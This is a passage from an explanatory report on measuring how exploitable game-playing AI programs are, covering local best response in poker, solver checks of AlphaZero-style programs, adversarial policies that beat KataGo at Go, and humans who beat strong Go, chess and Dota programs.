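Local best response picks the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and w is 40%. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 big blinds. Suppose also that a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold 60% of the time, and that local best response has a 25% chance of winning if the opponent calls. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 big blinds, so local best response bets.

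This is a legal poker strategy, and no legal strategy can win more on average than the exact best response. The strategy's expected winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, however crude its assumption about the rest of the hand. If it wins 3,000, the exploitability is at least 3,000, give or take sampling error. Another strategy may still win a great deal even if this one wins nothing.

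Lisý and Bowling tested two of the top three programs from the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1, and two older ones. The matches among the top three had all been very close, with margins below 24 mbb per hand. They also tested a program that distinguishes every hand but considers only pot-sized and all-in bets. The table gives the winnings of local best response in mbb per hand, with 95% margins of error between 37 and 152:

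| Actions open to local best response | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | No card abstraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold and call only | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Plus pot-sized and all-in bets, from the third betting round | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Plus 56 bet sizes, from the first round | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Plus 56 bet sizes, from the third round | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

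Each of the competition programs lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand in at least one setting. Folding every hand loses 750, so against a worst-case opponent these programs would lose less than a quarter as much if they always folded. Slumbot lost 4,020 here, compared with about 12 against the winner of the competition and 194 against GTO Wizard AI, though that last match may have used a different version of Slumbot.

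Much of the loss comes from card abstraction. Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 mbb per hand when local best response used only the bet sizes in Hyperborean's own simplified game, and extra bet sizes didn't increase this. The program without card abstraction is instead vulnerable to unfamiliar bet sizes. An exact best response limited to the program's own small set of bets wins only 90 mbb per hand, but local best response won 2,403 once it could use other sizes, because the program has to treat each unfamiliar bet as one of the sizes in its set.

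### When the lower bound is misleading

Local best response sometimes does worse with more options. When it could use 56 bet sizes from the first round, it won 574 from Hyperborean 2014, less than the 721 it won by only folding and calling. A true best response could never do worse with more choices, since it could ignore the new ones. Timbers and colleagues point to this as a flaw of the method. Lisý and Bowling attribute it to the method being greedy, making large bets before it has learned much about the opponent's cards or driving the opponent to fold before there is much in the pot.

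A player who always calls makes the problem easy to see. The best response waits until all the cards are out and then goes all-in whenever it has more than a 50% chance of winning. This happens in half of the hands, and it wins three quarters of those. With 200 big blinds each, its average profit is

> 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

Local best response goes all-in as soon as its chances of winning exceed 50%, even if later cards might change them, and wins only 34. It wins 49 if it can't bet until the third round. In limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues found that local best response recovered about 99% of the exploitability of a player who always calls, but only 65% for a player who acts at random. Learned best responses, which replace the poker-specific assumption with a trained network, did much better against the random player.

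Against the program without card abstraction, local best response lost 536 mbb per hand when restricted to the program's own bets, even though the exact best response in that restricted game wins 90. A loss by local best response is therefore weak evidence that a program's worst case is good. DeepStack, one of the first programs to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, also beat local best response, unlike the competition programs in the table. That result gives no upper limit on how much a better opponent might win against DeepStack.

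The bounds from local best response can't reliably rank programs either. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to local best response, and an exact best response might still win more against Act1 than against Slumbot. The test can show that a program's play is not near equilibrium, as it did for every competition program that Lisý and Bowling tried. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that methods for minimising exploitability typically still don't scale to games with very complex choices of action.

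### Superhuman and perfect play in solved games

Some board games have exact solvers, which can determine whether a move gives away a win. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used such solvers to separate superhuman play from perfect play. They define superhuman play as doing better than people or strong practical opponents, and perfect play as making an optimal move in every legal position. They trained programs in the style of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play with search, much as KataGo learned Go.

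The two games were Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

The Connect Four program chose a move rated best by the solver 78.5% of the time in 60 games against itself, but in only 33 of 56 randomly generated positions. All 60 games contained mistakes, and on average the first came at around the second move. The Chomp program played perfectly on square boards in the games that Kong and colleagues show. On a 10 by 11 board, it got the first move wrong in all 60 games and matched the solver on 47.4% of its moves in winning positions.

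Some of these mistakes may be harmless. For instance, the Connect Four solver gives faster wins a higher score, so it can mark down a slower move that still wins. Other mistakes turn a won game into a draw or a loss, but only if the opponent takes advantage. In the Connect Four games, the player to move was theoretically lost in 814 positions but went on to win from 117 of them (14.4%), because the other copy of the program made a mistake.

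Kong and colleagues see this as a reason self-play may fail to correct errors. If a player wins from a lost position, training pushes the network to evaluate that position as good. Their evidence comes from games between copies of a program and comparisons with a solver, so it doesn't show how well these programs would do against people.

They then added the solver's preferred moves to the training. The new Chomp program made no mistakes in any of its 60 games from the starting position on the 10 by 11 board, but it still chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions.

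Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call these two levels of mastery "champion" and "expert". A champion gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, perhaps by steering the game towards positions it understands. An expert finds an optimal move in every position that can arise. In a game without luck or hidden information, a champion already has zero exploitability, so becoming an expert would not improve its worst-case result from the starting position.

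Their test case was Nim, and the journal *Machine Learning* published the study in 2026. Nim players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There is a simple rule for perfect play. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is lost; otherwise the winning moves are those that make every count even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

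| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The counts for eights and ones are odd, and removing the whole heap of 9 makes them even.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on games with five, six and seven heaps. After 500 rounds of training, its network correctly classified positions as won or lost about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and close to 50%, the level of chance, with seven. The seven-heap program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions still rose for about 420 rounds before levelling off.

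More search often didn't help. At the start of the seven-heap game, taking seven counters from the heap of 11 wins, but the program spent only about 1% of more than four million search steps on that move. Zhou and Riis attribute the difficulty to the odd-or-even rule, because changing a single counter can reverse who is winning. They also trained the program on a five-heap variant in which each player has separate heaps and the rule doesn't matter, and it learned the best strategy within ten rounds. They don't claim to prove that no AlphaZero-style program could master Nim, and their program was small, with no more than 100 search steps per move in training.

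### Which mistakes can an opponent use?

One of their five-heap positions shows how a serious mistake can leave exploitability unchanged. The program correctly opens by taking the heap of 9. If it moves second, however, and its opponent mistakenly starts by taking two counters from the heap of 7, the remaining heaps are 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The program could now win by taking seven counters from the heap of 9, but it takes eight, which lets the opponent win. More than four million search steps did not correct this mistake.

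When the first player can force a win, a program that moves second has zero exploitability no matter how badly it plays, because its mistakes give the opponent nothing beyond what perfect play already guarantees. Those mistakes can still lose it games it could have won against people who open badly, so they lower its average-case strength against weak players without changing its worst case.

At the start of the seven-heap game, however, the program moves first in a winning position and can't find a winning move, so anyone who knows the rule can take over the win and keep it. The opponent needs no luck or special position, and can do the same in the next game.

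Chess programs also have blind spots of this kind, but their consequences are harder to judge. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between the programs Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish in which Leela could force checkmate in five moves. It missed the mate even after examining more than a million positions. To exploit such a blind spot, an opponent would have to reach a suitable position without losing the game first, and a list of missed moves doesn't show whether anyone can.

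## Programs trained to beat one Go program

A trained adversary has to win whole games from the starting position, so it can show whether an opponent can reach the positions where a program makes mistakes.

The training relies on freezing the victim's strategy. If both players keep learning, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. A frozen victim is just part of the other player's environment, so the other player has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which is to find by trial and error the way of acting that earns the most reward in an environment that doesn't change. The best possible solution is called the best response to the victim's strategy.

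### Learning a best response

Timbers and colleagues' method, approximate best response, trains an attacker in much the same way as AlphaZero. The attacker has its own policy and value network and searches before each move. The search explores the attacker's moves in the usual way but takes the victim's moves from the victim's own network. In games with hidden cards, the method also uses the victim's play to work out how likely each possible hand is, as local best response does.

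As with local best response, the attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Timbers and colleagues tested how tight this bound is in games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, such as cut-down versions of the card game Goofspiel and the board game Scotland Yard. Against rough approximations of an equilibrium, the attackers won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what an exact best response would win.

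How fast an attacker learns can also distinguish strategies with nearly the same exploitability. In Leduc poker, always folding has an exploitability of 1, and a strategy from only seven rounds of CFR+ has an exploitability of 1.01, but the attacker needed more training to exploit the CFR+ strategy.

The final version of the paper, from 2022, describes attacks on two Go programs that used AlphaZero's method but trained their value networks differently. The weaker program won 23% of its games against the stronger one. But the attacker trained against the weaker program won only about 20% of its games, while the attacker trained against the stronger one won about 40%. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the weaker program is less exploitable.

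The win rates don't quite support this. An attacker that copied its victim would win half of its games, so a best response must win at least half. Both attackers won less than half, so neither result shows that its victim's exploitability is above zero. The results show which program was easier for this particular learner to beat, but the other program could still be more exploitable.

The attacker went from losing most of its games to winning most of them when it was trained with a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing difficulty. It first faced AlphaZero with one search step per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read their chart as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 steps.

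### Why a failed attack proves little

The 2020 version of the paper includes a mostly unsuccessful attack on a chess program. Timbers and colleagues attacked versions of the program saved at different stages of its training. The attacker learned to exploit the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but none of the versions from 100,000 steps onwards. Timbers and colleagues believe that the attacker never found a way to win even occasionally against the later versions, so it had no wins to learn from.

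This chess program was not especially strong, yet the attacker could not learn to beat it. The program could beat Stockfish, a leading chess program with adjustable strength, at level 5 but no higher. The 2022 version leaves out the chess attack.

Poker provides another example. A learned attacker won 1,259 mbb per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot, less than a third of the 4,020 that local best response had won from the original without any training. (The higher figure relied on a piece of poker knowledge that the learned attacker didn't have, which was to check and call until the third betting round.)

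A successful attack is easy to interpret because anyone can replay the games. If an attack fails, the victim may have no serious weakness, or the attacker may have needed more training, easier early opponents or a better model of the victim.

### How to train an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues let their adversary run any position through KataGo's network and see the output, but not read the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. KataGo's weights are public, so this restriction was deliberate. It matches the situation of anyone who owns a copy of a commercial Go program. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

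"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" evaluates the attack by how much computation it needed as well as by its win rate. With unlimited computation, an attacker could train KataGo for longer and beat the old version with a stronger one, but this would not reveal a specific weakness in the old version.

The training differs from KataGo's self-play in two main ways.

1. The adversary plays against the frozen victim instead of itself, and learns only from the positions in which it is the adversary's turn. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. Learning from the victim's turns as well would teach the adversary to imitate the program it is supposed to beat.
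2. The adversary's search uses the victim's network to choose the victim's moves.

The change to the search matters because it lets the adversary favor traps that the victim is likely to fall into. Suppose a move wins if the victim replies with a certain blunder and loses otherwise. An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best reply, so once it finds that reply, it rates the move as close to worthless. If the victim's policy gives the blunder a probability of 90%, the adversary's search rates the same move at about 90%.

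This model of the victim is exact only if the victim plays without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's full search every time the victim is to move, but with 600 visits per move for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, it could take about 2.5 million network evaluations to choose one move. Because this requires so much computation, nearly all of their results come from an adversary that models the victim as if it didn't search.

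The adversary's network starts from random settings, as KataGo's own did. Starting from KataGo's finished network would have required access to the weights, and a random start makes the adversary more likely to find a strategy other than playing Go better. But a randomly initialised network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, which seems to be why the chess attack failed. KataGo's design helps because the network can learn its extra forecasts, such as who will own each point, even from lost games. A curriculum also helps. KataGo's developers have published networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary could start against a weak early one and move to a later one each time its win rate passed a threshold, usually 50%.

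The adversary's network is also small. Evaluating one position takes about a fiftieth of the computation that the strongest victim's network needs.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the strongest KataGo network of 2022 playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor. KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary's training used 0.13% as much computation.

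The adversary wins by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo could capture them all. KataGo passes without doing so, the adversary passes too, and the computer scores the game. Under the rules in use, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it, so the stray stones cancel most of KataGo's territory while the adversary keeps its corner.

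In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points, but it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

Go players objected that KataGo had really won these games. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. A human in KataGo's place might well have passed too, and would have won. The Go attack in the 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability* relies on scoring in the same way, as Timbers and colleagues acknowledge. The main text of the 2022 version doesn't describe how the attackers win, so they may or may not rely on scoring this way too.

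Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and that they had configured it to use. KataGo trains under many sets of rules, with the current set given to the network as input, and it trains under these rules at least as often as any others. Its optional settings for passing more like a human were off. This shows that KataGo made a mistake, though not necessarily one that has much to do with skill at Go. More important for a claim about superhuman programs, the attack fails when KataGo searches more. The adversary's win rate dropped to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move, and the attack no longer worked at 32 visits or more. KataGo needs about 128 visits to play better than any human, so the pass attack never beat a superhuman opponent.

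Wang and colleagues gave the more convincing reply by removing the mistake and attacking again. They added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside territory that is certain to be its own. The pass attack then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched program was almost as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits.

The patch also created a weakness. In some positions, whoever plays first in a certain area loses stones there, so both players should leave it alone. The patched program sometimes has to play there because it isn't allowed to pass. One adversary, trained from an early KataGo network instead of random settings, learned to set up such positions. It beat the patched program but lost to the original.

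### The cyclic attack

The main adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness, which the original program shares. Its 28-stage curriculum began with a small early network without search and ended with the 2022 network at 131,072 visits per move.

The adversary places a group of stones, which the victim surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, gradually fills the empty points next to it, and captures the whole ring at once. A competent human would see the danger and either make the ring safe or break out. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

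| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move in these games. The win rates are very uncertain because each comes from 50 games. The 95% confidence interval for the last one runs from about 58% to 84%, which is still above the 50% that a copy of the victim would score.

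All of these results are for a network from before KataGo's training included positions of this kind.

The games are rarely close. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight games against the victim with ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary depends almost entirely on capturing the ring. On boards smaller than 12 by 12, it doesn't set up the ring and doesn't win.

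The attack used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, or roughly 100 times as much as the pass attack. Most of that computation was for running the victim's search during the later stages. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The 14% and 7.6% figures may be too high, because the estimate of KataGo's training computation is a minimum.

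More search helps the victim. A Go expert on the team took ten games that the victim had lost to an earlier version of the adversary while searching 1,600 visits per move, and found the last position in each where the victim could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But the final adversary, which had trained against much deeper search, set traps that were harder to see. In its wins against the victim with ten million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against a victim with less search. The team also took five positions from games that the victim had lost with one million visits and gave it a billion visits to find the right move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

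The win rates may understate the victim's weakness. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against the victim with one million visits, but in five of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. In all five positions, it found a winning move once its search simulated some of the victim's search. In three of them, 100 simulated victim visits were enough.

It is less clear why KataGo misjudges the rings. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity in two positions that differ by a single stone, which completes a ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer and then diverged sharply in a few places in the 26th. This indicates where the network starts to process rings differently, but it doesn't explain the misjudgment.

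### How strong was the victim?

Nobody had played an official match between the 2022 network and top professionals. The claim that the victim is superhuman depends on a chain of comparisons, which starts from another Go program, ELF OpenGo, and uses Elo ratings:

1. An early version of ELF OpenGo with 80,000 visits per move won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. Wang and colleagues assume that it would beat the world's best player, rated 3,845, at least 90% of the time. That puts it at 4,245 or higher.
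2. ELF OpenGo's final version was about 150 points stronger, and the original KataGo of 2019 was slightly stronger again. At 80,000 visits, the original KataGo therefore rates at least 4,395.
3. Reducing the original KataGo from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points.
4. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the original KataGo at 1,600 visits, which puts it about 823 points lower.

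The result for the 2022 network without search is

> 4,395 − 834 − 823 = 2,738

With 512 visits, the network gains about 1,762 points, rising from the level of a weak professional to 4,500, more than 600 above the best human. The cyclic attack's main results are for 4,096 visits, where the network is even stronger.

Some of these steps are uncertain. A record of 20 wins out of 20 shows with 95% confidence only that the true win rate is above 83%, and one step extrapolates from 1,600 visits to 80,000. The estimate of KataGo's strength without search has some independent support, since three KataGo accounts that played that way on KGS ranked among leading European players. The margin at 4,096 visits is so wide that an error of several hundred points wouldn't change the conclusion.

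The calculation also assumes that there are no cycles among the players it compares. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary players and programs but gives absurd results for the adversary. A score of 97.3% would put the adversary about 620 Elo points above the victim and more than 1,200 Elo points above the best human. Yet the novice on the team beat the adversary by 36.5 points with black and by 65.5 with white.

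### Attacks on Go programs the adversary never trained against

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary against two other Go programs, giving Leela Zero up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo up to 80,000. With that much search, both programs usually beat KataGo with 128 visits and are probably superhuman. The adversary had never played either program, and its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves.

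The program trained to beat KataGo won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Scores this far below 50% don't put a useful lower bound on exploitability, but they are much higher than one would expect from a novice-level player, since even the best humans almost never beat these programs. They suggest that the weakness isn't unique to KataGo, and human players have since confirmed this by beating both programs with cyclic attacks.

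The low rates could mean that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are harder to exploit, or just that the adversary had trained against a different program. It did poorly even against a very early KataGo network, which is far weaker than the one it had trained to beat. Training a new adversary against Leela Zero would help distinguish the two explanations.

### A champion card-game program

A champion program also proved exploitable in Legends of Code and Magic, a two-player card game designed for programming competitions. Players build decks and then battle without seeing each other's hands. The champion, ByteRL, plays without search. In 2024, Haluška and Schmid trained an attacker that beat it about 90% of the time.

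Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, repeated this attack and then applied it to programs that search. A battle starts with about 2^101 possible combinations of hidden cards, far too many for the exact calculation that Timbers and colleagues used in poker. Rubin's programs therefore sample a few possibilities, consider several plans for the whole turn, and choose the plan with the best average result. This search is "unsound" because it isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium even with unlimited computation, which is a reason to suspect that it is easy to exploit.

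The attacker learned by trial and error against each frozen program in turn. The table gives the average of its last five win rates, along with each program's results against ByteRL:

| Program | Win rate against ByteRL | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteRL | About 50% | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 samples | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search with 64 samples | 56.6% | 69.3% |

ByteRL and the program with 16 samples look almost equal in direct play, which is all a tournament would measure, but their results differ by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them.

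The size of the gap is uncertain. Rubin trained only one attacker per program, so luck could explain some of the difference, as well as the surprising result that more samples made the program easier to exploit. The attackers' win rates are also only lower bounds on how exploitable the programs are, so search may have made the programs less exploitable or just made their weaknesses harder to learn.

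The two columns also come from different conditions. The search programs knew the opponent's deck when they faced the attacker, but not in the table's matches against ByteRL. The 50.5% win rate against ByteRL came from using 64 samples and assuming nothing about the opponent's deck. Knowing the deck raised that rate to 59.6%, so part of the resistance to the attacker could come from this extra information. Rubin's headline claim, a narrow win over ByteRL in 10,000 games under competition time limits, is for a different configuration, whose exploitability Rubin did not measure.

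## People who beat stronger programs by exploiting them

The adversary that beat KataGo queried KataGo's own network throughout its search. Nobody can do that in their head, so it wasn't obvious that a person could carry out the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player and one of the paper's authors, learned the attack by studying records of the adversary's games. He played without computer help, according to *Human games*, a page from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors worked.

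| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JBXKata005 | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | 3, 5 and 9 extra stones for the program | Won every time |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | Won; number of attempts not given |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | Won; number of attempts not given |

JBXKata005 runs a custom version of KataGo and was the strongest program available on the KGS server at the time. Its owner had no connection with the team. The 95% confidence interval for Pelrine's win rate against it is 68% to almost 100%. A person's results, like an adversary's, give a lower bound on exploitability, and this bound is well above the 50% that a copy of the program would score. Pelrine captured the ring of stones even in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

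Go players offset a difference in skill by letting the weaker side start with extra stones on the board. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional given nine extra stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine. The game value for a player with that head start is therefore presumably +1, a certain win, rather than the 0 of an even game. JBXKata005 lost with that head start, so its result of −1 was 2 below the game value, twice the largest possible shortfall in an even game.

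The other results are less precise. An evenly matched player would win at least six of nine games about a quarter of the time, so Pelrine's score against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits doesn't show that he was the favourite. It is still far better than an amateur would normally do. Someone with a one-in-20 chance of winning each game would win six or more in about one of every million nine-game matches. The wins at 100,000 visits show that the attack can work at that level, but not how often.

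Pelrine also had a stake in the result, and the only evidence that he played unaided is his own team's statement. An ordinary Go program would have been little help to him, though, because it would have misevaluated the same positions.

Players other than Pelrine have since repeated the attack. Wang and colleagues list human wins with it against the Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. They don't say who the players were, how many games they needed or how much search the programs used. A member of the team says in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the attack, that someone on the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving them a nine-stone handicap.

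The adversary itself rarely beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. People did better because they had learned the idea behind the attack and could adapt it to a program that played differently. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could find a weakness in a public program and use it against a private one.

### What the human does on the board

Pelrine follows the adversary's plan, luring the program into forming a ring around a small group of his stones and then capturing the ring. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win him the game.

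In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210. His encirclement was sloppier in a nine-stone handicap game against JBXKata005. It still had many holes at move 141, and the program could easily have secured its stones or captured some of his. It did neither and lost the group.

A human opponent would have plenty of time to react. Pelrine's team analysed a game in which the adversary beat KataGo playing with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary began surrounding KataGo's ring of stones around move 74, and KataGo could have saved it at any point until move 189. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving moves. KataGo was far ahead until the capture because the adversary had opened poorly, so a novice who rescued the ring would probably win.

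In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu, KataGo's creator, offers an explanation for the blind spot. In each layer of KataGo's network, a point on the board receives information only from the points right next to it. To count the liberties of a long chain of stones (the empty points next to it), the network has to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works if the chain has ends, but in a ring the total can keep circulating and include the same liberties more than once, so the network might count eight liberties for a group that has four.

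Wu was more than 70% confident that this is broadly right. He had found that editing the position to break the ring removes the misjudgment, even when the inner group stays surrounded. He also tried positions with rings on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them badly. He estimated that large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand normal games, so a network loses little in training by miscounting them.

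The attack still takes skill. According to the explainer, Pelrine is about 6 dan as an amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess, and most readers probably couldn't copy him. His handicap games suggest that he had more skill than he needed to win an even game this way. Go players usually count one extra stone per rank of difference, so someone several ranks weaker might also win an even game with the attack. That is a guess, because a handicap makes up for a difference in ordinary skill, and the attack may require something else. Wang and colleagues report no games that would settle the question.

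### Blocked positions in chess

Chess players exploited computers long before this, without learning how from a trained adversary. In 2008, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, beat Rybka, the top chess program of the time, in an online game where each side had three minutes in total.

Copeland, who remembers watching the game live, describes it in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Nakamura let Rybka push its pawns forward until they locked against his own and neither side could get through. He then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rooks need open lines, so they were worth little in this position, but Rybka was now winning by the usual count of material.

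In chess, either player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. As the draw approached, Rybka made the serious mistake of pushing a pawn to open the position. Nakamura later broke through and gave checkmate on move 271.

Nakamura's win against Rybka was one of many attempts to exploit a stronger program. Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, relays a reader's account of Nakamura repeatedly sacrificing pieces to block the position and then drawing under the 50-move rule. The computer had an online rating of 3600 and Nakamura one of about 3300. By the Elo formula, a player 300 points behind should score about 15%, so every draw was a good result for him. However, a series of draws doesn't show that the program's exploitability is above zero. Only wins can show that, and the Rybka game is a single, famous example.

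The speed of play matters too. Three minutes for 271 moves comes to about two thirds of a second per move, and Copeland says that Rybka was very short of time when it made its later mistakes. Still, more time wouldn't necessarily have fixed its judgment of blocked positions. Mackenzie gave one from his own play to another program, Fritz 9. After 15 minutes it still rated White 2.6 pawns ahead, although he thought any human could see within 15 seconds that White's rooks had no way in. (He conceded on reflection that White did have a few things to try, but he thought they all failed.)

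Copeland recalls that Nakamura and other masters found these methods by trial and error, while the program kept making the same strategic mistakes. KataGo doesn't learn from its games either, but a human professional who had lost a ring of stones to Pelrine would presumably watch for the same threat afterward. His 14 wins against JBXKata005 are therefore evidence of one weakness he could exploit reliably, but little evidence of how many others the program has.

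Chess programs have since become much stronger, and in 2025 LeelaKnightOdds beat Nakamura 14–2 in a series of fast games despite starting each one without a knight. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports this result and a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish misjudged a blocked position much as the older programs had. Stockfish rated its position as almost certainly winning, but its opponent, Leela Chess Zero, gave up its queen to set up a defence that Stockfish's pieces could not get through, and the game was drawn after 132 moves. McShane says that people can readily see why the defence holds. So at least one of the old blind spots survives in some form, but this game doesn't show that a human could still steer Stockfish into it without losing first.

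### OpenAI Five against the public

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. The program OpenAI Five, which controlled all five characters on its team, beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none in April 2019. When OpenAI (2019) announced the win, it invited the public to play the program online for four days, partly to find out how far people could exploit it or reliably beat it. OpenAI already knew that its earlier program for one-on-one Dota had been vulnerable to clever tricks.

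*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, mostly because they were losing. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, so counting them hardly changes the win rate.

The 42 human wins were unevenly spread. Only 29 teams won any games, and one team won ten, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Luck can't explain the ten wins, because a team with an average chance of winning, about 0.6% per game, would win ten or more games out of 100 less than once in a billion attempts. GamesBeat puts the win rate of the teams with at least one win at 24%. If that is their combined win rate, the 29 teams played about 175 games,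 and the other 3,164 teams lost all of their roughly 7,080.

WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* says that the program did not learn during the event and that teams repeated whatever had worked. It reports winning streaks of three to ten games for two teams, but Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports one team with ten wins and three others that won three in a row. Neither article says how many games the most successful team lost, so its win rate could have been anywhere from modest to very high.

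It is also unclear whether that team had found a weakness or was just very good at Dota. The players who beat OpenAI Five were mostly highly ranked. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses, but that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but the results fit it, since far more than 29 teams would probably have won if a simple exploit had spread among the players over the four days.

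The human teams also played a restricted version of the game, with only 17 of the 117 characters and without some items, so even a perfect record would not have shown that the program could cope with everything people do in ordinary Dota.

### Finding an exploit and using it

Four days is a short time to search for a weakness, given that players missed KataGo's problem with rings for years. Once a machine had found it, a person needed only some game records to learn the attack. Finding an exploit can thus be much harder than carrying it out, and a program may have held up against human opponents only because none of them knew what to try.

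Readers of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* disagreed about whether Pelrine's wins count as human wins. One commenter found it misleading to say that humans had beaten the program, because a machine had used a great deal of computation to find the strategy. The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare for opponents with a computer, and nobody credits the computer with the win. The commenter answered that training against millions of answers from a simulated opponent was at least a borderline case.

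Who discovered the strategy makes little difference to the worst case. Pelrine's games show that a person can win reliably with it, so KataGo can't be defended on the grounds that only another computer could exploit its mistakes. The strategy's origin matters more for predicting how a program will do against ordinary opponents, since most of them won't have a trained adversary to learn from.

In more recent matches, strong humans failed to exploit a fixed program. Niemeijer had time to experiment against Ataraxos, as did Mithraaaa against the Generals.io agent trained by Straka and colleagues. Unlike Pelrine, however, neither had a collection of games in which an adversary had already beaten the same program, which affects how to interpret their failures.

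## Attempts to train the weakness out of Go programs

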